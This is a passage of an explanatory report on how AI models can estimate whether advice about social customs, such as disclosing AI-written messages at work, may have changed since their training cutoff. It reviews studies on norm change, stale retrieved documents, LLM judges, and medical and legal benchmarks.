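The exponential comes from multiplying the chances that the custom stays the same over many short periods. At a rate of 0.4 a year, the custom has about a 3.3 percent chance of changing in any one month and a 96.7 percent chance of staying the same. Its chance of staying the same for 18 months is 96.7 percent raised to the 18th power, or about 54 percent. With ever shorter time steps, the result approaches exp(−0.6), or 55 percent, which leaves a 45 percent chance of change.

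Nobody seems to have measured r for either example, so the rates below are assumptions. The thank-you note gets 0.05, or one change every 20 years on average. Telling a colleague that AI wrote a message gets 0.4, or one change every two and a half years. The model answers in December 2026. Its stated cutoff is April 2026, but its knowledge of manners may stop earlier.

| Effective cutoff for manners | t in years | Thank-you note (r = 0.05) | AI-written message (r = 0.4) |
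|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 0.67 | 3% | 23% |
| June 2025 | 1.5 | 7% | 45% |
| June 2024 | 2.5 | 12% | 63% |

Moving the effective cutoff from June 2025 back to June 2024 adds 5 points for the thank-you note and 18 for the AI-written message. The two customs differ by more than either amount, 38 points when t is 1.5. A model that knows its effective cutoff only roughly can therefore still sort customs fairly well if it has a decent estimate of r. How high p must be before a caveat is worth adding depends on how much harm a needless caveat does.

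### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a custom as either changed or unchanged, but most customs shift by degrees. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) used two international surveys of social attitudes to compare answers to the same question in the same country in an older and a newer year. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule a very bad way to govern fell from 70 percent in 1996 to 39 percent in 2018, yet "very bad" was still the most common answer. The most common answer also stayed the same in 68 percent of the comparisons in which opinion had moved. Suppose the share of colleagues who mind an unlabelled AI message falls from seven in ten to four in ten. The sender's risk has dropped by almost half, but there is no clear yes or no answer to whether the custom has changed.

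Conventions also change in bursts. In early 2020, people in many countries stopped shaking hands within a few weeks, after generations in which the yearly rate of change was close to zero, so no estimate of r from older text would have predicted it.

A constant rate also implies that an old custom is as likely to change next year as a new one. Evidence from Wikipedia suggests otherwise, though it concerns text rather than conventions. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) sorts passages by type and fits curves to how long they lasted. In all six groups with any changes to fit, the risk of change fell with age. One of the fitted curves implies that the opening sentences of articles have a 77 percent chance of changing in their first 18 months and, if they survive, a 34 percent chance of changing in the next 18.

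Some of this is probably sorting. If a group contains volatile and stable passages, the volatile ones change early and the stable ones remain, so the group's risk of change falls even when each passage has a constant rate. Either way, if a custom has long gone unchanged, that is evidence for a low r.

Groups change at different times, so a single r for "offices" fits neither a newspaper that already labels AI text nor a building firm that has never considered doing so.

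*Chronocept* (2025) represents the validity of a statement as a curve over time, using three numbers for its location, width and skew. Such a curve can describe more than a single rate can, so a model could use it to express that advice is probably good for a year or two and might last much longer. But a model that can't estimate a single rate for a custom is unlikely to be able to estimate all three numbers.

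### A slow custom and a fast one

The best evidence on ordinary manners is *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). People in 22 societies rated, on a six-point scale, how appropriate 12 behaviours are in ten situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview. Eriksson and colleagues compared ratings from 2023 and 2024 with those an earlier team collected between 2000 and 2003. Six of the 12 behaviours show the range of changes in the ratings.

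| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 45% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

People mostly still frown on what they frowned on twenty years ago. Even the rating for crying, which moved the most, rose by only about 0.04 points per 18 months if the change was steady. Advice on when it is acceptable to cry in public is therefore nearly as good after 18 months as when it was new.

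Eriksson and colleagues compared only two points in time, though, so they can't tell whether the change was steady. Their recent participants were also young (27 on average), and many were students. The researchers didn't ask about gifts or letters, so the results support a low r for thank-you notes only by analogy.

Attitudes to larger questions vary more in how quickly they change. Most change slowly, but a few change a great deal. Saha and colleagues made 10,360 comparisons of old and new survey results from 72 countries, on subjects such as religion, trust and gender roles. For each one, they measured how far the average respondent would have to move along the answer scale to turn the old results into the new ones. That distance was 3 percent of the scale or less in a quarter of the comparisons, and a fifth of the scale or more in 4 percent of them.

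AI use at work is an example of fast change. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that, according to the polling company Gallup, the share of American employees who use AI at work rose from 21 percent in the second quarter of 2023 to 50 percent in the first quarter of 2026. That is an average of about 16 points every 18 months, but the rise was uneven. Gallup described total use as flat in the last quarter of 2025, after sharp increases earlier, and use then rose four points the next quarter.

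These polls measure use. What the running example needs is a poll that puts the same question about disclosure to similar people year after year, and there seems to be none. There are only single surveys, mostly by companies with something to sell:

- BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* covers a survey by Slingshot in which 45 percent of all employees kept quiet about using AI.
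- In a survey by the marketing agency OutreachX, which BetaNews' *Shadow AI?* describes, 45 percent of workers had used AI without telling a manager, and 48 percent of desk workers would be uncomfortable telling one.
- Of more than 1,500 British workers, a third did not tell bosses or senior colleagues, and 13 percent discussed it openly with senior staff, according to HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’*.
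- Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, cites an April 2026 survey by ResumeBuilder. Among workers already anxious about layoffs, 63 percent had never told their manager that AI was doing the work.

The surveys asked different questions of different people, so their numbers don't establish a trend, and the two figures of 45 percent don't establish stability. The questions were also mostly about telling a boss, whereas the user in the running example wants to know about a colleague who received the message. So the rate of 0.4 remains a guess. The surveys support only the weaker claim that AI use at work has spread very fast and that many people who use it don't say so.

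### Collections of norms without dates

Researchers have also compiled large collections of social norms for training and testing AI systems. These contain very little about time, so they are little help in finding r.

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to write the 155,000 norms in *NORMBANK*. An entry classes a behaviour as expected, okay or unexpected for a person in a given role and setting. Drinking coffee in a café, for example, is normal for a customer but not for a barista on duty. Entries can specify the season, a holiday or the time of day, but Ziems and colleagues describe no field for the year. The annotators were all English speakers living in the United States in 2022, so the collection as a whole can be dated. Ziems and colleagues say they have no data on how quickly it becomes less reliable, and they ask people not to use it for personal advice.

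In *NORMSAGE*, Fung et al. (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to extract norms from conversations, including dialogue from television series such as *Friends*. They point out that each norm applies to the period of its conversation, which for *Friends* ended in 2004. But when they had GPT-3 check the norms, they asked only whether each one was correct or acceptable, without mentioning a period. A norm could fail because it was out of date, or pass because GPT-3's idea of manners was equally old.

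*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to write down the norms that apply to a situation, so that a second model can use them in its answer. The method works well, raising the share of answers that reflected a reference norm from 52 to 77 percent with one small model. The training data came from 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates by source, country and wording, but they mention no dates and do not list ageing among the limitations. The second model would receive a norm that lapsed ten years ago in the same form as a current one, and the better it follows the norms it receives, the more likely it would be to repeat the outdated one.

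*NormGenesis* (2025), which generates dialogues about social norms in several languages, calls its list of norms a "time-bounded snapshot" and recommends tracking how norms shift.

Researchers could estimate r, the annual rate of change, by asking new American annotators a sample of the NormBank questions in 2026. If 18 percent of the labels had changed in four years, r would be −ln(0.82)/4, or about 0.05. The main difficulty would be separating change from ordinary disagreement, since outside evaluators judged only about half of the original entries fully correct.

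### Signs of volatility in the training text

Without measurements of how fast a custom changes, a model has to estimate the rate from what people have written about the custom. Some features of that writing are useful, though each sometimes misleads.

Text about AI-written messages contains plenty of disagreement. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, a software company's account of its own study, reports that people gave lower ratings to workers who mentioned using AI, but that this stigma nearly disappeared in companies that celebrate AI use. When workplaces differ this much on a custom, it is probably still changing. But people also argue about thank-you notes, and an argument can go on for decades without being settled. Disagreement is a better sign of change when the balance of opinion differs between older and newer text, which a model can detect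 only if it knows roughly when the text was written.

**Recent introduction.** If a custom has lasted *a* years and nothing else is known about it, a rough rule puts the chance that it ends within the next *t* years at *t*/(*a* + *t*). The rule assumes that the present is as likely to fall near the end of a custom's life as near its start. For a century-old thank-you custom, the chance over 18 months is 1.5 percent. Expectations about AI-written messages were about two and a half years old in mid-2025, which gives 38 percent, not far from the 45 percent from the assumed rate. The rule fails for handshakes in 2020, because the pandemic disrupted them regardless of how old the custom was.

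Dependence on a new technology is one sign that advice may have aged. Listening to headphones became more acceptable in nearly every society that Eriksson and colleagues compared, and the spread of portable music players and smartphones is a likely reason. The acceptability of crying changed more, though crying depends on no device, so this sign misses some changes. It is more useful for splitting one piece of advice into parts. For example, technology has little to do with whether to thank an aunt for a scarf, but a lot to do with whether a text message is enough.

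Some conventions are set out in rulebooks with dated editions. The American Psychological Association's style manual accepted the singular "they" for a person of unspecified gender in its seventh edition, published in 2019, ten years after the sixth. A model can use these dates to warn that a newer edition may exist, and name the book to check. It can do the same for an employer's AI policy. However, a new edition changes only some of the rules, and many customs change without any rulebook recording it.

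All four signs apply to AI-written messages at work. People have long disagreed about thank-you notes, some etiquette manuals cover them, and new technology affects only the choice of medium. A model that combined the signs would therefore rate advice on thank-you notes as much less volatile than advice on AI-written messages.

### How well models make this judgment

No one appears to have tested whether models can rank customs by how likely they are to change. The closest experiment concerns facts. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) labelled questions in several languages by whether their answers change over time. They tested whether 12 language models could tell the two kinds apart, both by asking them and by looking for signs of uncertainty in their answers. A small classifier trained for this task gave the best results. This suggests that developers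 could use such a filter to flag questions whose answers change, but to do the same for manners they would first need reliable labels.

Models misjudge changes in public attitudes in both directions. Saha and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to predict how a country's population had answered a survey question in an older and a newer year. When opinion had moved a lot, the models usually got the direction right but underestimated the change. When opinion had barely moved, they predicted a noticeable change in 30 to 36 percent of cases. A model that makes these errors would sometimes fail to warn that its advice may be outdated and sometimes warn unnecessarily.

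Even without a gap between its training cutoff and the present, a model may describe the past. When Saha and colleagues left the year out of the prompt, the newest survey was the closest match to the prediction in only 46 to 48 percent of cases. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) reports a related result for newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Naming a country in the prompt cut the models' errors about its values by more than 60 percent, but adding the year made almost no further difference.

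*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots detect when something a user told them earlier is no longer true. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. For each of 400 such scenarios, the researchers asked directly whether the old fact still held. They also made a request that assumed it did, such as for a bicycle maintenance plan, and an ordinary request that depended on the new situation, such as for a week's commuting plan. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55 percent right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 16 percent. Both came out in early 2026, and newer models may do better.

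*STALE* tests personal facts, and every scenario contains a remark that overturns the old one, so it provides no evidence on whether a model can estimate how long a statement stays valid without such a remark, which is the usual situation with manners. When the later remark concerned the same fact as the earlier one, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change 92 percent of the time if asked directly, but only 30 percent of the time if the user took the old fact for granted. A user who assumes that nobody sends thank-you notes any more could mislead a model in the same way. Models also did worse when a change in one thing undermined something else, as the injury did with the cycling. Similarly, a model could know that half of American employees use AI and still repeat advice from a time when few did.

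Chao and colleagues built a prototype with a separate checking step that decides, whenever a new remark arrives, which older facts to keep, retire or mark as unknown. It raised the score of an older model, GPT-4o mini, from 9 to 68 percent.

### Which claims should carry a caveat at all

Much advice about behaviour includes moral judgments as well as conventions, and a date suits a moral judgment badly.

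The usual way to separate moral rules from social conventions comes from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel. As *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) summarizes it, people see moral violations as more serious than conventional ones, as wrong everywhere and not just locally, and as wrong even if an authority permits them. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) gives the examples of punching a boy in the face, which is a moral violation, and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, which is a conventional one. A family could make T-shirts acceptable by asking mourners to wear them, but its permission would not make the punch acceptable.

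A caveat about the training cutoff makes sense for advice against wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. That rule holds because mourners expect it of one another, so if they have stopped expecting it since the cutoff, the advice is wrong. Advice against punching someone needs no such caveat, because the reasons for it don't depend on what people have come to expect since then.

Software hasn't always distinguished unconventional behavior from immoral behavior. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi, an early research model that gave moral verdicts, called 11 of 16 harmless but odd acts "wrong", including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. Today's models are far more capable, so that result is mainly of historical interest.

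The distinction is also less clear than the examples suggest. In 2007 the philosopher Daniel Kelly and colleagues pointed out that most of the supporting experiments had used playground incidents. They asked adults about other harms, such as an officer whipping a sailor. People were much more willing to accept the whipping on a ship three hundred years ago, when it was normal practice, than on a modern one. By Turiel's criteria, they were treating a serious harm like a convention, wrong in one period and tolerable in another. A defender of the distinction can answer that people were excusing the officer for following the practice of his day, but didn't think the whipping was right.

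Everyday manners are mixed as well. Eriksson and colleagues found that people object to some behaviours because they are inconsiderate, which is close to a moral complaint, and that norms against such behaviours became stricter over the twenty years. So a model can't rely on sorting whole topics into two categories. It can check whether a particular piece of advice would change if nobody minded any more when people ignored it. The advice on thank-you notes would change, at least in large part.

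A model that attached its training cutoff to all its advice might tell a user that humiliating a junior colleague in public "was considered wrong as of my cutoff". That sentence reports what people thought instead of making a moral judgment, so someone who sees nothing wrong with humiliating people could agree with it. It gives the user no reason to refrain, and it implies that the cruelty might become acceptable if opinion changed.

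One argument for qualifying moral advice is that people have revised some of their moral judgments. Saha and colleagues note that Canadian attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022. A model trained only on text from 1900 would have given confident moral advice on marriage, race and punishment that few people now accept, and today's text may contain comparable mistakes. On this view, a model that never qualifies its moral judgments is overconfident.

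The possibility that a moral judgment is wrong is a good reason for humility but a weak reason for a caveat about the training cutoff. Somebody may have a better argument, and that is as true on the day of the cutoff as it is eight months later. Where people seriously disagree, a model can say so and explain why, which helps the user more than a date does. A model should date claims about opinion, such as survey figures, and facts that a moral judgment depends on, such as whether a product is safe.

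Advice on AI-written messages includes claims about both convention and ethics. What colleagues expect to be told about a routine message is a convention that changes quickly, so a model can attach a date to its claim about those expectations. The advice not to pass off a chatbot's apology as one's own remorse rests mostly on honesty and can be left undated.

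## Wording the caveat and pointing to a current source

A model can warn the user in several ways, from giving a general reminder of its training cutoff to running a search and reporting the results with their dates. The illustrative answers below are for the person who asks in December 2026 whether to tell a colleague that AI wrote a message. The model's cutoff is again April 2026.

### From a reminder to a dated source

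The weakest caveat is a general reminder: "For a routine message, you generally don't need to mention it. My training data has a cutoff date, so this may have changed." OpenAI's sample phrase "If my information is up to date" is another example. Readers who would otherwise have trusted the answer completely can decide to check it, but they don't know how old the advice is, which part is doubtful or where to look.

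People who publish advice also use general reminders. Mississippi State University Extension's *Good manners require handwritten responses* (2012) is a column on thank-you notes. The university has since put a 52-word notice above it, headed "Information Possibly Outdated", that gives the release date and suggests searching the site for newer material. The notice applies equally to everything in the column. Readers have to work out for themselves that the advice to write three to five personal sentences probably still holds, while the recommendation of a 99-cent app that mails photos as postcards needs checking.

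Attaching a date to the advice is more useful and takes fewer words: "For a routine message, you generally don't need to mention it, at least as of April 2026." Readers can compare the date with what they know. If their employer introduced an AI policy in September, the advice predates it. The date also helps someone who saves the answer and rereads it a year later. But it does little for readers who haven't heard of any changes, and it can make the advice look more current than it is, because the model's knowledge of office manners may stop well before April.

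A more specific caveat also covers what may have changed: "You generally don't need to mention AI help with a routine message, such as one about a meeting. In spring 2026, people still disagreed about whether to mention it in messages that call for more care, such as feedback on someone's work, though AI help was becoming more common." The reader can then send the meeting message without checking current norms and check only before sending feedback.

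It helps to include the direction of change when the model has that information. The Ethel, a publication for older women from the American membership organisation AARP, tells readers that emailed condolences are acceptable and that emailed wedding invitations are becoming more so. Someone who reads this several years later can guess that emailed invitations have probably gained further acceptance. The direction is harder to give for AI-written messages. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60 to 51 percent in about a year, while the share who use it at least weekly rose from 12 to 17 percent. As use grows, people might stop caring about disclosure, as they did with spell-checkers, or they might tire of AI text and want it labelled. A model that has information only about use should not present it as a trend in what colleagues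 expect.

A referral lets the reader settle the question. The model could add, "If you're sending feedback, check whether your staff handbook covers AI. If it doesn't, ask your colleague whether they'd want to know you used it." A handbook contains the employer's rule, and a current etiquette guide describes what people in general expect, but only the colleague knows what they personally mind. For a dress code or a gift, the person to ask is the host.

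The sender may have to ask whether colleagues mind messages that sound like AI. The notes to *Episode 597* of the podcast from the Emily Post Institute, an American etiquette organisation, advise against telling people that their writing sounds like AI, because they are likely to take offence. A colleague who follows that advice won't complain, so silence after earlier messages isn't evidence that nobody minded.

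Finally, a model can search before it answers. It might find The Irish Times' *Rules of AI etiquette* (2026), which recommends being upfront, checking accuracy and sparing other people "workslop", meaning careless AI-generated work. The model could then answer, "Probably not for a routine message, though I found no general rule. On 28 September 2026, The Irish Times advised people to be upfront about AI at work, so I'd mention it if you're sending feedback." The reader can open the article, check its date and judge whether it applies to their office, without relying on the model's memory. Unlike the other answers, this one includes evidence from after the cutoff. Even so, asking a colleague is a better way to learn what they expect than relying on a newspaper's advice.

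### Placement and length

A caveat at the end of an answer seems to apply to everything above it, including moral advice that needs no date, such as the advice not to pass off a chatbot's apology as one's own remorse. If the model instead puts "as of April 2026" inside a sentence about using AI for routine messages, the date applies only to that sentence.

A referral fits better at the end, because the reader would check the handbook after reading the answer. So a model can split the caveat, putting the date beside the doubtful claim and the referral last. When the user has asked for a draft as well as advice, the caveat should stay outside the draft, or the user may paste it into the message to the colleague.

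Anthropic asks Claude to keep its caveats brief, but a brief caveat can still be specific. In the sample answer, the date takes six words and is more useful than the general reminder, which takes twelve. The sentence on what may have changed and the referral total 48 words, several times the length of the advice. That length is reasonable for an uncertain question with something at stake, but in an answer about thank-you notes it would obscure a simple yes.

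A model can often save words by making the advice conditional. "If your workplace has an AI policy, follow it" takes nine words and remains correct whether or not the employer has written one since the model's training cutoff.

### When there is nothing to check

A suggestion to check current guidance only helps if that guidance exists. Kaye, in *Unclear AI rules risk driving talent away from UK employers, survey suggests*, describes a survey by the software firm Red Eagle Tech in which 54.5 percent of full-time desk workers in Britain lacked a clear, enabling AI policy from their employer. Some of them may work for employers who ban AI, since a ban is clear but not enabling, so the share with no rule at all is probably smaller. Many people will still find no help in their employer's handbook.

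Colleagues may not agree either. In *It's Not Illegal, But It's Rude* (In the Meantime, 13 November 2026), Bianca Wylie describes major differences of opinion inside organisations about what is right and wrong with AI. She adds that people never discuss them because they don't know how to raise the subject.

Etiquette advisers offer guidance, but on related situations. In *I'm Writing a Friend's Eulogy. Can I Use AI?*, Lizzie Post says that using AI for ideas or structure is fine if the writer reworks the result in their own voice, and that a writer who is later complimented on the eulogy doesn't have to mention AI. The Irish Times recommends being upfront. These answers are compatible because mourners and colleagues need different things from a text, but a user who looks up "current guidance" could find either one.

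When no settled rule exists, a model should say so instead of mentioning its cutoff, and then offer another way to decide. Sarah Newman of Harvard University's metaLAB suggests one in *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. She expects norms to emerge, but until they do, she advises people considering AI for their wedding vows to imagine telling their partner, and not to use it if they would be uncomfortable.

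Newman's test suits personal messages better than office ones, and it depends on the sender's conscience. Danielle Hass, who studies consumer behaviour at Kennesaw State University, ran experiments with invented scenarios about AI-written personal messages and found that everybody felt guilty, including people who had used AI before. The test would therefore rule out nearly all such messages. But someone who felt no discomfort would pass it even if the recipient minded strongly.

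Telling the recipient about AI use also has a drawback. According to Scott Claessens, a researcher at the University of Bristol, people view AI users negatively even when they are honest about it. A model that simply recommends disclosure as the safe choice would leave this out.

For the colleague question, an answer that admits the lack of a rule could be: "There's no settled rule about this. For a routine message, I wouldn't mention it unless your workplace asks you to. For anything more personal, I'd suggest writing it yourself if you'd feel awkward telling your colleague that AI wrote it." The answer has no date and no referral, but the reader can act on it.

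A model with web search can check that guidance exists before recommending it. Without search, it can word the caveat to fit whether or not guidance exists, as the answer above does with "unless your workplace asks you to".

### When the search returns an old page

A model can search for current evidence, but the pages it finds may be outdated. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this, using facts that had changed on Wikipedia and models that are now several generations old. The models tended to answer that they were unsure when they had no page to consult, but often gave a confident wrong answer when they had only an outdated one. A search can therefore lead a model to drop a caveat it was right to give.

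An outdated page can also lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. For *Stale-Document Poisoning* (September 2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 cases in which official sources had reversed an earlier answer, in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They asked a model each question without documents and kept the ones it got right. Then they asked those again with one outdated document in the prompt and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

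On medical questions, an old document labelled only with its year made Llama 3.1 8B abandon 30 percent of its right answers and Qwen2.5 7B abandon 37 percent. When the researchers told the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66 and 75 percent. These are small models, but GPT-5.5, a far stronger one from April 2026, also abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right without help. Models given an up-to-date document nearly always followed it, but they followed old ones too.

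Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates help. For 50 of the reversals, they showed a model the same old document twice, once with the question dated before the advice changed and once with it dated after. A model that used the dates properly would switch from the old answer to the new one.

| Model | Dates only | Plus a sentence on when the old advice stopped applying |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
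| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

Smaller models improved much less. The result suggests that models reading a source respond much more to an explicit statement of what lapsed and when than to a date. That fits the case for a caveat that names the change, although people may respond differently from the models in this experiment.

Pages about manners lack such a sentence because customs seldom end on a particular day. A model that finds old advice to follow every texted thank-you with a handwritten note has at most the page's date to indicate that the advice may be outdated. In the experiment, the date made little difference even when a definite change had taken place.

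When a question is about AI-written messages, a model can partly work out for itself where older advice stops applying. Advice on office email from before chatbots became popular can't describe what colleagues expect of people who use them.

### Choosing among several pages

A search usually returns a mixture of old and new pages, some of which don't quite fit the question. The October study *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions whose answers typically change over days or weeks, as sports results and political news do. GPT-5.4 got the highest score, 48.6 percent from memory and 70.1 percent with OpenAI's own web search. When it used DuckDuckGo instead, it scored 36.1 percent, lower than with no search.

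To find out where answers went wrong, Hu and colleagues checked whether the search had found the necessary pages. They also reran the model with only those pages and, if it succeeded, ran it again with the other pages added back. Among GPT-5.4's failures, 89 percent involved a mistake in handling the pages and 28 percent involved a failure to find them (some involved both), so better search alone would not have fixed most of the failures.

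In a second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 mini fixed sets of pages:

| Pages in the prompt besides the correct ones | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same, plus invented claims and old pages with new dates | 43.1% |
| The same, with the web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages did the least damage, probably because the model could usually answer correctly by picking the newest page. On the set with invented claims and visible addresses, having the model first judge each page for relevance and reliability raised the score from 43.1 to 57.6 percent.

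Hu and colleagues studied facts that change much faster than manners, and each of their questions had a right answer on some page, which may not be true of questions about conventions. Two of the problems still apply. One is that a source may address a slightly different question. Someone who asks about a colleague may get an answer based on the ABC News story, which is mainly about partners and family. Because the story is recent, the mismatch would be harder to notice, so the model should mention whom a source is about as well as its date.

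The other problem is that old advice can appear recent. The Emily Post Institute says on its page about thank-you notes that sending a written one is never wrong, advice that could date from almost any decade. The page also advertises the Centennial Edition of a handbook first published in 1922, so a model might date the advice to 2022 or later. But a website can update its advertising without changing the advice. The model shouldn't present a date inferred this way as the publication date.

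### Whether a second model would notice

Some developers have a second model, called a judge, check an answer before the user sees it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026) tested whether four such judges notice that an answer cites a replaced document. The study used 48 technical standards for the internet, each replaced by a newer one. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, and in some tests also a line from a record of replacements. For 24 of the 48, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

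| Judge | No record | Old standard listed as in force | "No replacement recorded" | In force, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

When given the faulty record, all four judges missed replacements that they could detect from the documents alone, and they mostly did so without comment. The line "no replacement recorded" was true, but it misled them nearly as much as the false line.

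When the judges were warned that the record was incomplete, three of them regained most of their catches, but their false alarms also returned. Shah and colleagues had included 48 older standards that newer ones had updated but not replaced, so they were still in force. With the record and no warning, Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrongly called none of these replaced. With the warning, Gemini wrongly called six replaced and GPT-5.5 eight, the same numbers as with no record. The judges seem to have responded to the warning by going back to their own reading of the documents, without learning which entries to doubt.

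The numbers come from a small set of technical standards, but the problem also applies to manners, because a search for news that a custom has ended will usually find nothing even when it has. The caveat "I found nothing to suggest that this has changed" would then be true but would give the reader unjustified reassurance. A developer could warn the model that pages about manners are rarely marked as outdated when newer advice replaces them. Judging by Shah and colleagues' results, that would probably make the model more likely to notice outdated advice, but also more likely to doubt advice that still holds.

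When sources carry no notice that they have been replaced, a model can compare sources of different ages. In 2012, Mississippi State University Extension allowed a text message as a first thank-you if a handwritten note followed. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), the advice columnist Dear Abby told a gift-giver that a handwritten note was still the gold standard but that a text was better than no acknowledgement. Two writers aren't enough to establish a trend, and they may always have disagreed about texting. Their agreement on the handwritten note is more informative because it held over ten years in which texting became widespread. A model that found both sources could recommend the note without a caveat and, if the user asked about sending only a text, explain that opinions have differed.

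## What models do when the right answer may have changed

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether models warn users when asked about a custom that changed after their training cutoff. The closest evidence on manners covers changes from before the cutoff. The best evidence on how models handle outdated advice comes from medicine and law, where revisions have dates and official texts.

### Twenty years of manners

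In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate how people in a given country rate everyday behaviour, such as arguing at a party. In one part of the study, each model estimated today's average rating and the rating twenty years earlier. The researchers compared the estimated change with the change between two surveys, the same ones that showed headphones and crying becoming more acceptable. The comparison covered 120 combinations of behaviour and situation in 26 societies.

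| Model | Right direction of change | Same, without headphones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 62% |
| Always guessing "more acceptable" | 56% | 51% |

Three of the four models did no better than chance. Gemini did better, but it estimated changes at only about a quarter of their measured size.

The same models ranked behaviours within one society well, with estimates that correlated with the survey ratings at 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. So a model can estimate fairly well what people accept and still fail to identify which way opinion has moved. That is a reason to distrust a caveat that gives the direction of change without a source.

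The two surveys questioned different people, so part of the measured change may come from the samples. The prompt also asked for only a number, so the models could not add a caveat. These changes happened while people were writing the models' training text, so models should have even more trouble with a change after the cutoff.

### Revised medical guidelines

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a test built from clinical guidelines that professional societies had revised. The researchers used language models to find successive versions of the same guideline, extract a point on which two versions differed, and turn it into a multiple-choice question. Each of the 721 questions has five options: the current recommendation, the one it replaced, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". The researchers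 asked every question three times, with the options in a different order each time.

| Model | Current answer | Superseded answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 8% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 16% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 25% | 6% |

The remaining replies were wrong in some other way or unusable. GPT-5 gave the outdated answer six times as often as it said it didn't know. GPT-4o, an older model, gave half as many outdated answers as GPT-5 but also far fewer current ones.

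Whether GPT-4o's caution was worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *w* points. Per 100 questions, GPT-4o scores about 45.0 − 9.3*w* and GPT-4.1 about 71.1 − 19.9*w*, so GPT-4o scores higher only if *w* is above about 2.5. In an ordinary accuracy score, *w* is zero, so guessing is the best policy.

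TempoMed-Bench doesn't let models give the current answer with a caveat, so it measures whether they abstain, not whether they warn. Its questions also name the year of the guideline, which makes them easier in that respect than a patient's would be.

Accuracy was steadily lower for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that one cause is thin coverage of recent material in training text. A model that adds a caveat only for possible changes after its cutoff would therefore miss changes from the year or two before the cutoff.

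The researchers also tested whether models knew when a recommendation had changed. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked each model whether it agreed with the old statement and with the new one. An ideal model would switch to the new statement in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so in about 4 percent of cases, and in 78 percent its answers fluctuated without a coherent pattern. The sample was small, probably 55 guidelines. Still, a model that can't date a published revision probably can't date a change in thank-you note etiquette either.

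Search tools helped only a little. GPT-5's score rose from 80 to 85 percent with one set of tools and fell to 77 percent with another. (It starts at 80 percent here, apparently because this comparison leaves out unusable replies and "I don't know".) In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model found the right guideline, but a web search also returned conflicting documents.

### Amended statutes

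*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested how language models answer legal questions when the law has changed after their training cutoff. Its 115 questions, written with a language model's help and checked by lawyers, concern German provisions amended after 1 November 2024. In one, a tenant objects to a termination notice by email on 20 February 2025. Until the end of 2024, the objection had to be in writing with a signature, but since January 2025 an email is enough. A model could have inferred from the date in the question that the events took place after its cutoff.

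ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data ended before the amendments, answered the questions. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample. The table shows the share of answers with full marks for the outcome and for applying the right version of the law.

| Setting | ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | ChatGPT-5.1: version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7: version |
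|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge only | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
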